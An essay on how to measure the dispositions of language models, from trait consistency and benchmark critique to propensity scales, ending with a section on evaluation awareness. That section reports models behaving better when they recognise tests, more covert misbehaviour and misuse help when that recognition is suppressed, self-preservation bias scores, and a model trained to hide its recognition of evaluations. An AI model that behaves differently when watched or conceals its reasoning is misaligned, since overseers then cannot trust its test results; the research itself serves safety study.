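A model has a trait at a given value consistently to the extent that its scores stay close to that value from one sample to the next. Ward and colleagues measure this by the mean squared deviation from the value. Suppose one model scores 30 per cent in every sample, while another scores 10 per cent in half the samples and 50 per cent in the rest. Both average 30 per cent, but the mean squared deviation from 30 is 0 for the first model and 400 for the second. In one experiment, Ward and colleagues measured how often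 OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 expressed anti-LGBTQ sentiment in answer to 100 yes-or-no questions, and repeated the sampling 100 times. GPT-4 did so least often, and its scores varied the least.

This definition is close to the regularity account, because it treats a trait as a summary of behaviour and doesn't mention what causes the behaviour. But it goes beyond what a model has done, because it uses the probabilities of the model's responses to a range of inputs, including some that nobody has tried.

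Their definition of intention is explicitly counterfactual. Suppose a user says they are having a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. By this definition, the model intended the user to call one if it would have given different advice, such as to take an aspirin, had the user said an ambulance was already on its way. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying also depends on how the output changes with the input.

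Ward and colleagues require consistency partly to avoid crediting a random program with traits that it shows only by luck, but the requirement doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions at random, and its score is the percentage of "yes" answers. With 100 questions in each sample, its scores average 50 per cent with a mean squared deviation of 25. With 10,000 questions, the mean squared deviation falls to 0.25, so by this standard the program has a very consistent trait.

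Suppose a second program always says yes to questions about people and no to questions about animals, and the tester draws questions at random from a large pool with equal numbers of each. Its scores will have the same average and variance as the random program's, but someone who knew how it worked could predict its answer to any question in the pool, which nobody could do for the random program. A tester could tell the two programs apart by scoring the two kinds of question separately, but would first have to suspect that the kind of question mattered. Voudouris and colleagues ask testers to form such hypotheses before they start testing.

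### Which system has the disposition?

Someone who says that "the model" has a disposition may mean the base model, which consists of the architecture and parameters alone. They may instead mean the base model together with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Or they may mean the whole product, which may also include a search tool and filters that block certain answers.

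Harding and Sharadin count only the architecture and parameters as the model. These define a function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. Harding and Sharadin treat everything else as background conditions, even the procedure that uses the scores to pick a token. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all of a model's evaluations should count as part of the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates a system's identity, such as its version and architecture, from the context in which it operates, such as its settings and tools.

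The choice affects what a result means. Suppose a base model would answer a dangerous question, and its system prompt doesn't prevent this, but a perfect filter blocks the answer before the user sees it.

| Subject | What belongs to it | What belongs to the circumstances | What the blocked answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Architecture and parameters | System prompt, filter and user's message | The filter masks a disposition that the base model has |
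| Model with its system prompt | The base model and the prompt | Filter and user's message | The filter masks a disposition that the combination has |
| Whole product | All of these except the user's message | User's message | The product is not disposed to give the answer |

Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and the box together may not be, so testers have to know which they are measuring. They think no single choice of what to test is always right. Every evaluation should cover the system that people use, but a safety evaluation may need to examine the base model more thoroughly, because a hard enough shake can break the glass inside the box. A real filter can also fail, unlike the perfect one in the table.

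The subject could also be smaller or larger than any of these. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. At the other extreme, some tests measure how much an AI system helps a group of people do something dangerous. Voudouris and colleagues note that the outcome may depend more on the people than on the system.

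### Can a prompt change an intrinsic disposition?

Voudouris and colleagues define a disposition as a stable, intrinsic feature of a system, but a prompt can greatly change what a model does. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides materials for measuring 28 propensities, including risk aversion, each on a scale from −3 to +3, and uses system prompts to shift a model along these scales. If the same base model is cautious under one prompt and reckless under another, its caution doesn't seem to be intrinsic.

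Earlier parts of a conversation can have a similar effect. Ward and colleagues began conversations with ten answers, some harmful and some not, and measured how harmful the model's next answers were. GPT-4's answers were about as harmful whatever came before, but an older model, davinci, mirrored the earlier answers. After a long enough run of untruthful answers, however, GPT-4 tended to give untruthful answers too.

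One way to keep dispositions intrinsic is to treat the prompt as part of the circumstances. The base model then has a single, complicated disposition to be cautious under one prompt and reckless under another, much as a capacity in Cartwright's sense can produce different behaviour in different arrangements. But then we can't call the base model risk-averse without saying under which prompt. Another way is to treat the model and its prompt together as the thing that has the disposition. That combination may be intrinsically risk-averse, but changing the prompt creates a new combination, and test results for the old one don't directly apply to it.

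Either choice is consistent if testers keep to it. Voudouris and colleagues treat a model with a system prompt as a different system from the base model, but they also treat the way a prompt presents a request as one of the incentives. The instruction "be a careful adviser" could therefore be part of the subject when a developer puts it in the system prompt, and part of the circumstances when a user types it.

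Other abilities depend on things clearly outside the system. Whether a model can break into a particular company's network depends on that company's defences. If the company repairs its software, the model loses this ability without changing, as a key loses its power to open a door when the owner changes the lock. Voudouris and colleagues include the word "intrinsic" in their definition, yet they cite McKitrick's defence of extrinsic dispositions in support of it. They could drop the word without losing much, since their method requires only that the system stay the same while the situation varies.

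### Causes and probabilities

Voudouris and colleagues also say that a disposition specifies a causal structure and is not a statistical regularity. But they propose to estimate a conditional probability, and Humeans have no objection to conditional probabilities. Lewis's best system can contain laws of chance.

A conditional probability alone doesn't distinguish a cause from a correlation. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice more often in reply to long messages than to short ones. The length itself may make no difference if people who write long messages are also more likely to claim a professional reason for asking. To find out, a tester could add or remove the professional reason while keeping the length the same, and then vary the length alone. A claim about the model's disposition needs evidence from interventions like these, not just a score on the test questions.

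It doesn't make the account anti-Humean, because Humeans also believe in experiments and have their own theories of causation and counterfactuals. So Voudouris and colleagues give good reasons not to identify a disposition with a frequency in a test, but no reason to think it is a power over and above the Humean mosaic.

Language models may even fit the Humean view better than glasses do. The parameters are stored numbers, which look like occurrent properties. Together with the architecture, they fix the score of every possible next token for any input within the permitted length, including inputs that nobody has ever typed. A Humean can therefore say that what the model would do in an untested case depends on these numbers and on the laws that apply to the computer. An opponent can answer that the computer still has to do the calculation, and that it does so because of its circuits' dispositions.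 This is the same dispute that Humeans and their opponents have about dispositions in general, and no evaluation of the model will settle it.

### How much of Cartwright's standard is met?

Voudouris and colleagues don't cite Cartwright, so the following comparison is not theirs. She thinks an exact science requires each capacity to belong to a feature that scientists can identify independently, to have an exact form and strength, and to combine with other capacities by a known rule.

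AI capabilities mostly fail the first requirement. Testers can inspect a model's parameters without running it, but they find out how good it is at arithmetic by giving it sums. Voudouris and colleagues want testers to measure the situation independently, such as the number of steps in a problem, rather than the capability. This is like applying Coulomb's law by measuring the distance between two bodies directly but learning about their charge only from how they move. In this respect, being good at arithmetic is more like Cartwright's irritability than like charge.

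Testers can partly meet the second requirement. A curve that gives the probability of success at each level of difficulty has a definite form, and testers can compare its strength across models. But Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory yet of which features make a problem difficult for a language model, or which cues most strongly encourage deception.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. In the phishing example, the model attempts 10 per cent of requests and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts, so its overall success rate is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 per cent. This calculation holds for any model. If a new incentive raised the attempt rate to 50 per cent and the model still succeeded in 90 per cent of its attempts, the overall success rate would be 45 per cent. But the 90 per cent rate might not stay stable, for example if the requests the model used to refuse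 were also the more difficult ones. Harding and Sharadin claim this kind of stability for one particular change when they say that training a model to refuse leaves most of its capabilities intact.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero and colleagues report that a program trained on test results predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from capabilities alone. The improvement involved the tendency to answer without the necessary information, and it appeared on tests such as those in which half the questions had no answer in the text supplied. They add that a propensity that helps predict success in one domain may be irrelevant in another. Physicists can add forces for a combination of masses and charges that they have never tried, but a program trained on past results gives no similar assurance that its predictions will hold for a new combination of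 skills and incentives.

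## Measuring a disposition instead of reporting a score

People usually assess an AI system's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and report the share it answers correctly. MATH, for example, contains 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. If a model solves 62.5 per cent of them, its developer will probably present that figure as a measurement of the model's mathematical ability. Voudouris and colleagues deny that the figure measures this, and compare the practice to an odd way of taking the temperature of a cup of tea.

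### Tea at 62.5 per cent

Suppose we want to know how hot a cup of tea is but have no theory of how heat makes liquids expand. We collect things that seem to respond to heat: several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with a single mark on it, a piece of chocolate, your hand and mine. We dip each in the tea and note whether the liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or the hand flinches. Five of the eight respond, so we report the tea's temperature as 62.5 per cent.

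This score depends partly on the tea's temperature, because hotter tea would set off more of the indicators, but it also depends on which indicators we happened to collect. If we added two more tubes and the liquid passed the mark in both, the score would rise to 7 out of 10, or 70 per cent, although the tea was no warmer. We also couldn't use the score to work out whether the tea would melt a piece of wax, whereas we could use a thermometer reading if we knew the wax's melting point.

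A benchmark score has the same limits. If the problems are a fair sample of a larger collection, 62.5 per cent is a good forecast of the share of further problems from that collection that the model would solve. We can't infer from it which problems the model would get wrong, or how it would do on a different mixture. The sample is also often not fair. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than a quarter of which used whatever questions were convenient. Fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support their comparisons. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt and the required answer format, and a weaker model can outscore a stronger one if the weaker model's training data contained questions similar to those in the benchmark.

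A score is good enough for someone who only wants to predict how a model will do on more questions from the same source. But it is a mistake to treat the score as a property of the model alone, because it also depends on the questions.

### What red-teaming finds

Testers looking for harmful tendencies more often use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a system into bad behaviour. If one of 2,000 prompts gets a model to give instructions for making a bomb, the developer learns of a real weakness and can try to fix it.

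The one-in-2,000 figure depends on the attackers' choice of prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the model would give such instructions to the public. The attackers chose prompts they expected to work, and other attackers would have chosen differently. Voudouris and colleagues object that red-teaming can't distinguish behaviour that appears only under contrived provocation from behaviour that would appear in many ordinary situations. The model might be like the concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one corner, or like a champagne glass.

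This is a good objection to using red-teaming to measure a propensity, but not to red-teaming in general. If a developer claims that a model never gives instructions for making bombs, a single failure refutes the claim, however contrived the prompt.

### Difficulty inferred from failure

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams and personality tests, seems to offer something better than an average. It separates the ability of whoever takes the test from the difficulty of each question. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

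p = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. If ability is one unit higher, it is about 73 per cent, and if it is one unit lower, about 27 per cent. A statistician doesn't know any of these abilities or difficulties in advance, but estimates them all together from a record of who got which questions right.

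Voudouris and colleagues think this is circular when it uses only the record of passes and failures. A question counts as difficult because many models failed it, and a model counts as able because it passed questions that others failed. Two questions might have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, for example because one requires a long calculation and the other depends on an obscure definition. So a tester who knows a question's difficulty, b, still doesn't know what made it hard or how to write another that is equally hard.

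They also object that a model's estimated ability depends on which other models were tested. Part of this dependence is harmless. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so statisticians have to choose a zero point, such as the average ability of the models tested. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a much stronger model, at 4, is added. The average is now 1, so the original three move to −2, −1 and 0. They haven't got worse, and the gaps between them haven't changed.

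If the formula fits, those gaps shouldn't depend on which other models took the test, apart from chance error. The objection is more serious if the formula doesn't fit. When one group of models does badly on long calculations and another on obscure definitions, no single ranking of the questions by difficulty is right for both groups. Adding more models from one group can then change the gaps as well as the zero point.

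The criticism doesn't apply to every use of item response theory. In some experiments on working memory, people have to remember a list while they process distracting material. From a theory of how memory works, psychologists can predict, before anyone attempts the task, that it will be harder if the distracting material is the same list in a different order than if it is the list in its original order. According to Voudouris and colleagues, most applications of item response theory to AI lack a theory of this kind.

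### Varying the situation

What they want to estimate instead is the function p(v | π, θ), where the upright bar means "given".

| Symbol | Meaning | For a fragile glass | For a model's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | A probability between 0 and 1 | How likely the glass is to break | How likely the model is to be right |
| v | The behaviour | Breaking | Giving the correct final answer |
| π | Features of the situation (not the number 3.14) | The force of the blow | The number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying |
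| θ | Properties of the system that affect the outcome | What the glass is made of | Whatever the model has learned that helps or hinders it |

Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps. A tester first specifies the system, such as a base model or a whole product, and then hypothesises which features of the situation affect its behaviour. Next, the tester finds a way to measure those features before the test begins, without looking at how the system performs. This avoids the circularity in item response theory, because a feature such as the number of digits in a sum is the same whoever attempts the sum. Finally, the tester keeps the system fixed, varies the features, and estimates how the probability of the behaviour changes.

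Their main example is multi-step arithmetic, but they give no data for it. Invented figures for two models illustrate what the method could add to an average.

| Type of problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit numbers, 2 steps | 95% | 95% |
| 2-digit numbers, 8 steps | 90% | 40% |
| 8-digit numbers, 2 steps | 40% | 90% |
| 8-digit numbers, 8 steps | 25% | 25% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each type, both models score 62.5 per cent. Yet a company that needs to add pairs of large numbers should choose model B, since model A gets most of those problems wrong. The averages also depend on the mix of questions. If three-quarters of the problems had 8-digit numbers, with the number of steps still evenly split, model A would score 47.5 per cent and model B 60 per cent.

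The third feature in their example is carrying. Adding long numbers usually involves more carrying than adding short ones, so the tester has to vary length and carrying separately. If model A does well on long sums that need no carrying, the length of the numbers wasn't the problem.

This doesn't have to take more questions than a benchmark does. Five levels of each of the three features make 125 combinations, and 100 problems each come to 12,500, the same number as in MATH. If a model's true success rate on one combination is 90 per cent, its result on 100 problems will typically be within about 3 points of that. Arithmetic is an easy case, though, because a computer can write and mark the problems. A cybersecurity task may take hours to run, and testers who can run only a few dozen would have to assume some shape for the curve and fit it to sparse results.

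Voudouris and colleagues also give the example of a propensity to answer honestly under pressure. The tester varies how much moral justification the user gives for the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. But they propose to score whether the system gives disallowed how-to advice, which is different from whether it is honest. If advice on picking locks is disallowed, a model can follow the rule by falsely claiming to know nothing about locks, and would break it by truthfully explaining how to pick one.

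The example therefore measures compliance with forbidden requests, whatever it is called. The test doesn't match the property it is supposed to measure, a fault they find in many benchmarks. Their four steps don't prevent this mismatch, because the steps concern only the system and the situation. A tester also needs a reason to think that v is the right behaviour to count.

### Too much or too little

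For most capabilities, more is better, so a model that is better at arithmetic should do at least as well on any sum. Propensities are often different because too much or too little can cause failure, as when an investor loses money by being reckless or timid. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build a formula for such cases. Each question has an ideal band, and a model is likely to succeed if its propensity lies inside it.

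One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A model that is too risk-averse will take the $10, and a very reckless one will try for the $500. They give this question a band from −3 to 1 on a scale from −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse).

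With l and u for the lower and upper limits of the band, and θ for the model's propensity, the probability of success is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and r is half the width of the band. One factor in the numerator falls towards zero when θ is too low, and the other when θ is too high. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes success certain at the middle of the band, however narrow the band is.

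The number a′ controls how steeply success falls away at the edges. It equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is a slope that the researchers choose. This makes the edges steeper for narrow bands and keeps the probability at each limit close to a half. For the question about the gamble, r is 2, and with a slope of 1, a′ is about 1.65. The formula then gives these values:

| Propensity θ | Probability of success |
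|---|---|
| −3 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.17 |

If the upper limit is infinite, so that a model can't have too much of the property, the formula becomes the usual one for capabilities. The same mathematics then covers both kinds of disposition. But the formula fits the example imperfectly. A model at 0 has no bias about risk and should always choose the gamble worth $15, yet the formula gives it only a 90 per cent chance of doing so, because the middle of the band is at −1.

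To estimate a model's propensity, θ, the researchers ask it many questions with different bands and find the value that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. For example, a model that gets most questions with a band from −3 to 1 right and most questions with a band from 0 to 3 wrong probably has a propensity below 0.

Both limits of the band are necessary because very different questions can have the same middle. The middle is 0 for a question that only a perfectly neutral model would get right, whose band has no width, and also for a question on which the propensity makes no difference, whose band extends infinitely in both directions.

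### Seven prompts and twelve models

The researchers tried the method on twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias and not a lack of ability. (The main text gives about 250 questions for each propensity, but an appendix counts between 348 and 359.) GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, assigned each question its band using written guidelines.

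In one question about risk, a researcher can choose $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2 per cent chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the first option is clearly best. GPT-4.1 gave this question a band from −1 to 3. The rationale was that a mildly risk-seeking model would still answer correctly, but a strongly risk-seeking one would not.

Each model answered the questions with no system prompt and under seven system prompts, which ranged from an absolute preference for one extreme, through neutrality, to an absolute preference for the other. The researchers calculated the correlation r between the level each prompt asked for and the level they estimated from the answers. A value of 1 means the estimates rose in a straight line with the requested level, and 0 means there was no linear relationship.

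In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, r was at least 0.9, but only four of the twelve models reached that level for introversion. The lowest value was 0.12, for a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and it was that low almost entirely because of one prompt. When the researchers told the model to be absolutely introverted (−3), they estimated its propensity at +2.74, close to the extravert end. For the other six prompts, r is about 0.9.

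This could be because the model failed to follow the instruction or because the method has a weakness. The estimate uses only whether each answer was right, not which wrong answer the model chose. A model that always takes the introverted option and one that always takes the extraverted option may both get most questions wrong, which can make it hard to tell from their scores which extreme each is at. Recording which option each model chose would help to separate them.

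### How much better are the predictions?

If propensities are real and stable, information about them should help predict how models do on tests not designed to measure them. The researchers therefore repeated their comparison of predictions with and without propensities on six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and LSAT, American admission tests for college and law school. They first gave the program ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, then added each question's bands for three propensities.

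The predictions were judged by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing produces 0.5 and perfect ranking produces 1.

| Questions | Average gain in AUROC from propensities | Models that gained | p-value |
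|---|---|---|---|
| From a benchmark left out of training | 0.019 | 10 of 12 | 0.0068 |
| From benchmarks used in training | 0.0015 | 8 of 12 | 0.38 |

The gain on unseen benchmarks is small. Out of 1,000 such pairs of questions, the program would put about 19 more in the right order, compared with only one or two more on familiar benchmarks. The p-value of 0.0068 is the probability of a difference at least this large on unseen benchmarks if propensities had no effect. It suggests that the gain was not just luck, but the calculation assumes that the twelve models were independent, and they came from only four families.

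The predictions also didn't use the models' estimated propensities, such as a score of 0.8 for risk aversion. Instead, the program learned which bands a model tended to succeed on. So the result supports the view that a question's bands contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence that a propensity measured on one set of questions carries over to another.

### Twenty-eight scales

In October 2026, Romero and colleagues, an overlapping team, released a battery of 8,376 questions covering 28 propensities, which range from impatience and the need for power to altruism, narcissism and respect for tradition. GPT-4o wrote each question to distinguish two neighbouring levels of a propensity, and those levels determined the question's intended band. GPT-5.1 then read the question and the guidelines, without seeing the intended band, and assigned its own.

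The two bands matched exactly in 30.5 per cent of the questions, far more than the roughly 4 per cent expected from picking at random among the 28 possible bands on a seven-point scale. In 83.2 per cent of the questions, neither limit was off by more than one level. Exact matches were much more common for cooperativeness (62.1 per cent) than for psychopathy (6.2 per cent).

An error of one level can greatly change a prediction. If the upper limit for the question about the $30 gamble were 2, not 1, the formula would give a model at θ = 2 a 52 per cent chance of success instead of 17 per cent. Agreement between the bands wouldn't show that they were correct. Romero and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth, because language models wrote the questions from the same guidelines they later used to rate them. The researchers checked whether the materials were consistent and did not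 estimate the propensities of any AI system.

### Advice in everyday dilemmas

Most conversations with a chatbot are very different from a multiple-choice question about gambles. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, used situational judgment tests, which assess someone by what they recommend in a realistic dilemma. The researchers turned statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires into 2,357 dilemmas, each with one course of action that expressed the trait and one that went against it. For each dilemma, ten people chose between the two actions, and 25 models each gave advice in their own words 20 times.

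In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people would have waited. Grok 4, a model from xAI, advised booking the trip at once. Even the leading models in the study went against the majority in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of cases where 80 to 90 per cent of people agreed.

Where people were almost evenly divided, most models still gave the same advice more than 90 per cent of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this overconfidence. The result is less striking, though, because their prompt encouraged the models to commit to one course of action, and because they compared 20 answers from one model with single answers from ten different people. One person might give the same answer to the same dilemma 20 times without being overconfident.

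The study's most useful result for measuring dispositions is that models' self-reports can differ from their advice. When asked how far they agreed with the questionnaire statements, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. Yet in dilemmas where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, a shorter account for Google's website, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) conclude only that self-reports may have limited validity. At the least, a tester who wants to know how a model advises people should look at its advice rather than its description of itself.

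By the standard of Voudouris and colleagues, however, a model's rate of impulsive advice is still an average over a collection of dilemmas. The testers would be measuring a propensity if they also rated each dilemma in advance for features such as how soon the offer ends and how much money is at stake, and then tested how the advice changed with those features.

### Instructions and defaults

Setting a model's propensity with a prompt is a little like checking a thermometer in ice water and boiling water. If the reading goes up when the temperature does, the instrument is working. The high correlations in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* are useful evidence of this kind.

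But a prompt is an instruction, not a known quantity of risk aversion. The prompt for level +2 tells the model to take the safer option unless, for example, the risky one is worth more than twice as much on average. The questions use the same seven-level scale, so a model that follows the prompt will get an estimate well above zero, whatever it would do without the prompt. The correlation therefore mostly measures how well the model follows instructions about risk, rather than the model's own attitude to risk. Following such instructions is also a disposition, and it matters to anyone who worries that a user could make a model reckless.

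Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, followed the risk prompts well, with a correlation of 0.95, and its estimated propensity under them ranged from −0.90 to 3.30. With no system prompt, the estimate was −2.79, far more risk-seeking than under any of the seven prompts, so nobody could have worked out its default from the prompted results.

A model's own propensity should be measured from the unprompted results, but for risk aversion these are hard to interpret. For the other eleven models, the fitted curve explained almost nothing about which questions the model got right. This may be because a model without a strong bias gets most of these easy questions right, which leaves little variation for the curve to explain. Harder choices between closely matched options might reveal more.

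Another approach is to change the model's circumstances while leaving its character alone. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the environment and measured how each affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 language models across 11 test environments. They classed six features as strategic and six as non-strategic, because behaviour that responds to strategic considerations would be more worrying. The two groups contributed about equally to explaining the models' behaviour, and the influence of the strategic features neither grew nor shrank as models became more capable. There was some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals. This method comes much closer to finding out how p(v | π, θ) changes with π, since no prompt has told the model which propensity to display.

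## When a test hides or changes what it tests

Even when testers vary the incentives in a situation, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently because of it, the results are a poor guide to what the model does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness can act as a mask by keeping a disposition from showing. Tests can also mislead in ways that resemble finks and mimics.

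### Good behaviour that depends on the test

Suppose a model tends to lie about unfinished work when a deadline is close. A tester creates such a deadline, but the scenario looks artificial, so the model recognises a test and tells the truth. Recognising the test masks the tendency to lie without removing it, just as packing protects a glass without making it less fragile. Unlike packing, which goes wherever the glass goes, the signs of a test are mostly missing in ordinary use.

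To find out whether recognising the test masks a model's disposition to lie, the tester has to prevent that recognition while keeping the deadline and the unfinished work the same. If the model then lies more often, its honesty depended on recognising the test. If it still tells the truth, recognition probably wasn't the reason for its honesty.

As with a poison and its antidote, someone could instead describe a single disposition to lie about unfinished work unless there are signs of a test. Either way, testers need to know how well models recognise tests and how much that changes their behaviour.

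### Can models recognise a test?

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best overall AUROC was 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. On transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), the best AUROC was 0.95.

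Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on twelve newer models with 746 transcripts. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did better than the same company's older ones. But scores also depended on which model had produced the transcripts of real use. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. So the choice of transcripts can change which model seems best at recognising tests.

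Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to the conclusion that models "know" when they are in a test. A program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. Similarly, a model that can classify a transcript when asked may not notice anything about its own situation unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so otherwise. They add that nobody has checked whether models answer the question honestly.

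To study whether models recognise tests without being prompted, researchers read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In a study from September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, counted how often a model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Hobbhahn says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late version of a model in one experimental training run.

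That run rewarded the model for solving problems and was not meant to make it safer. According to a passage quoted in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, it was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. But safety training can have the same effect. Hobbhahn reports that training intended to reduce covert misbehaviour at least doubled the rate in o3, even though an early stage of this training excluded examples that mentioned a test.

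OpenAI later found that its models had come to reason more about how they would be graded or monitored, in games as well as in tests of safety and ability. So the habit doesn't seem to be a reaction to a few badly designed tests. But how often a model mentions a test doesn't establish whether recognizing the test changes what the model does.

### Removing the recognition

Apollo and OpenAI tried to answer the second question by editing a model's reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested, covert misbehaviour increased. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, it decreased. We would expect both results if recognising a test masks a disposition to misbehave. The edits didn't account for all of the model's behaviour, and Hobbhahn suggests that deleting a remark may not fully remove the model's recognition of the test.

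Other researchers use steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input. They look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes tests from real use, then add or subtract it while the model is running. Hobbhahn describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing patterns associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more often.

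Anthropic found weaker effects in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. According to Anthropic's conclusions, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but had little effect on other kinds of misbehaviour.

Anthropic interpreted the result in two ways. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in ordinary use than in tests, in which case its recognition of tests had hidden this tendency. Or noticing that a request looks artificial may be part of how it recognises misuse in general, including with real users. In that case the experiment damaged the model's ability to recognise misuse, and the increase is weak evidence about ordinary use. Thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is right. Testers could, for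 example, check whether the model is as cautious with misuse requests it takes to be real as with those it takes to be tests.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* provides some evidence against a mask. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering experiments on two models, which had these bias scores:

| Model | No steering | Recognition suppressed | Recognition encouraged |
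|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | Nearly unchanged | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

If recognising the test had been hiding a stronger bias, suppressing that recognition should have raised the scores, but neither score rose. The Nemotron model does seem to show less bias when it recognises a test. But without steering, words suggesting recognition appeared in only 0.8 per cent of its reasoning, so there may have been little to suppress.

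The Qwen model's score fell whichever way the researchers steered it. A simple mask can't explain this, because suppressing and encouraging recognition should then have opposite effects. The falls may be partly chance, since the model's results vary a lot, or steering in either direction may disturb the model. Researchers can check for such a disturbance by adding an equally large but random pattern to the activations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs normally, in 10 per cent when researchers suppress recognition, and in 9 per cent when they add the random pattern. Most of the increase under suppression would then come from the disturbance.

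### Recognition that goes unmentioned

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures.

| Measure of recognition | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
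| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Recognition of the test fell by nearly four-fifths when measured by the models' reasoning, but more than tripled when measured by their answers to a question asked afterwards. Neither figure shows what happened during the interaction, because the question may have led the newer model to think of a test for the first time.

Activations may not settle this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate test prompts from real ones in six models with publicly available parameters. The best probe for each model had an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign that it recognised a test, and the probe gave little indication of which outputs would. The correlation between the two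 measures never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the models a random pattern did at least as well.

Steering along the same pattern still made the models mention tests more often in most of the cases Heidari and colleagues tried. So the pattern can affect what a model writes, even though it doesn't show whether the model has recognised a particular test.

To find out whether any method could reveal this, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model whose recognition of tests they could observe. They trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on more than 160,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers could then use the sign to label each answer by whether the model believed it was being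 evaluated.

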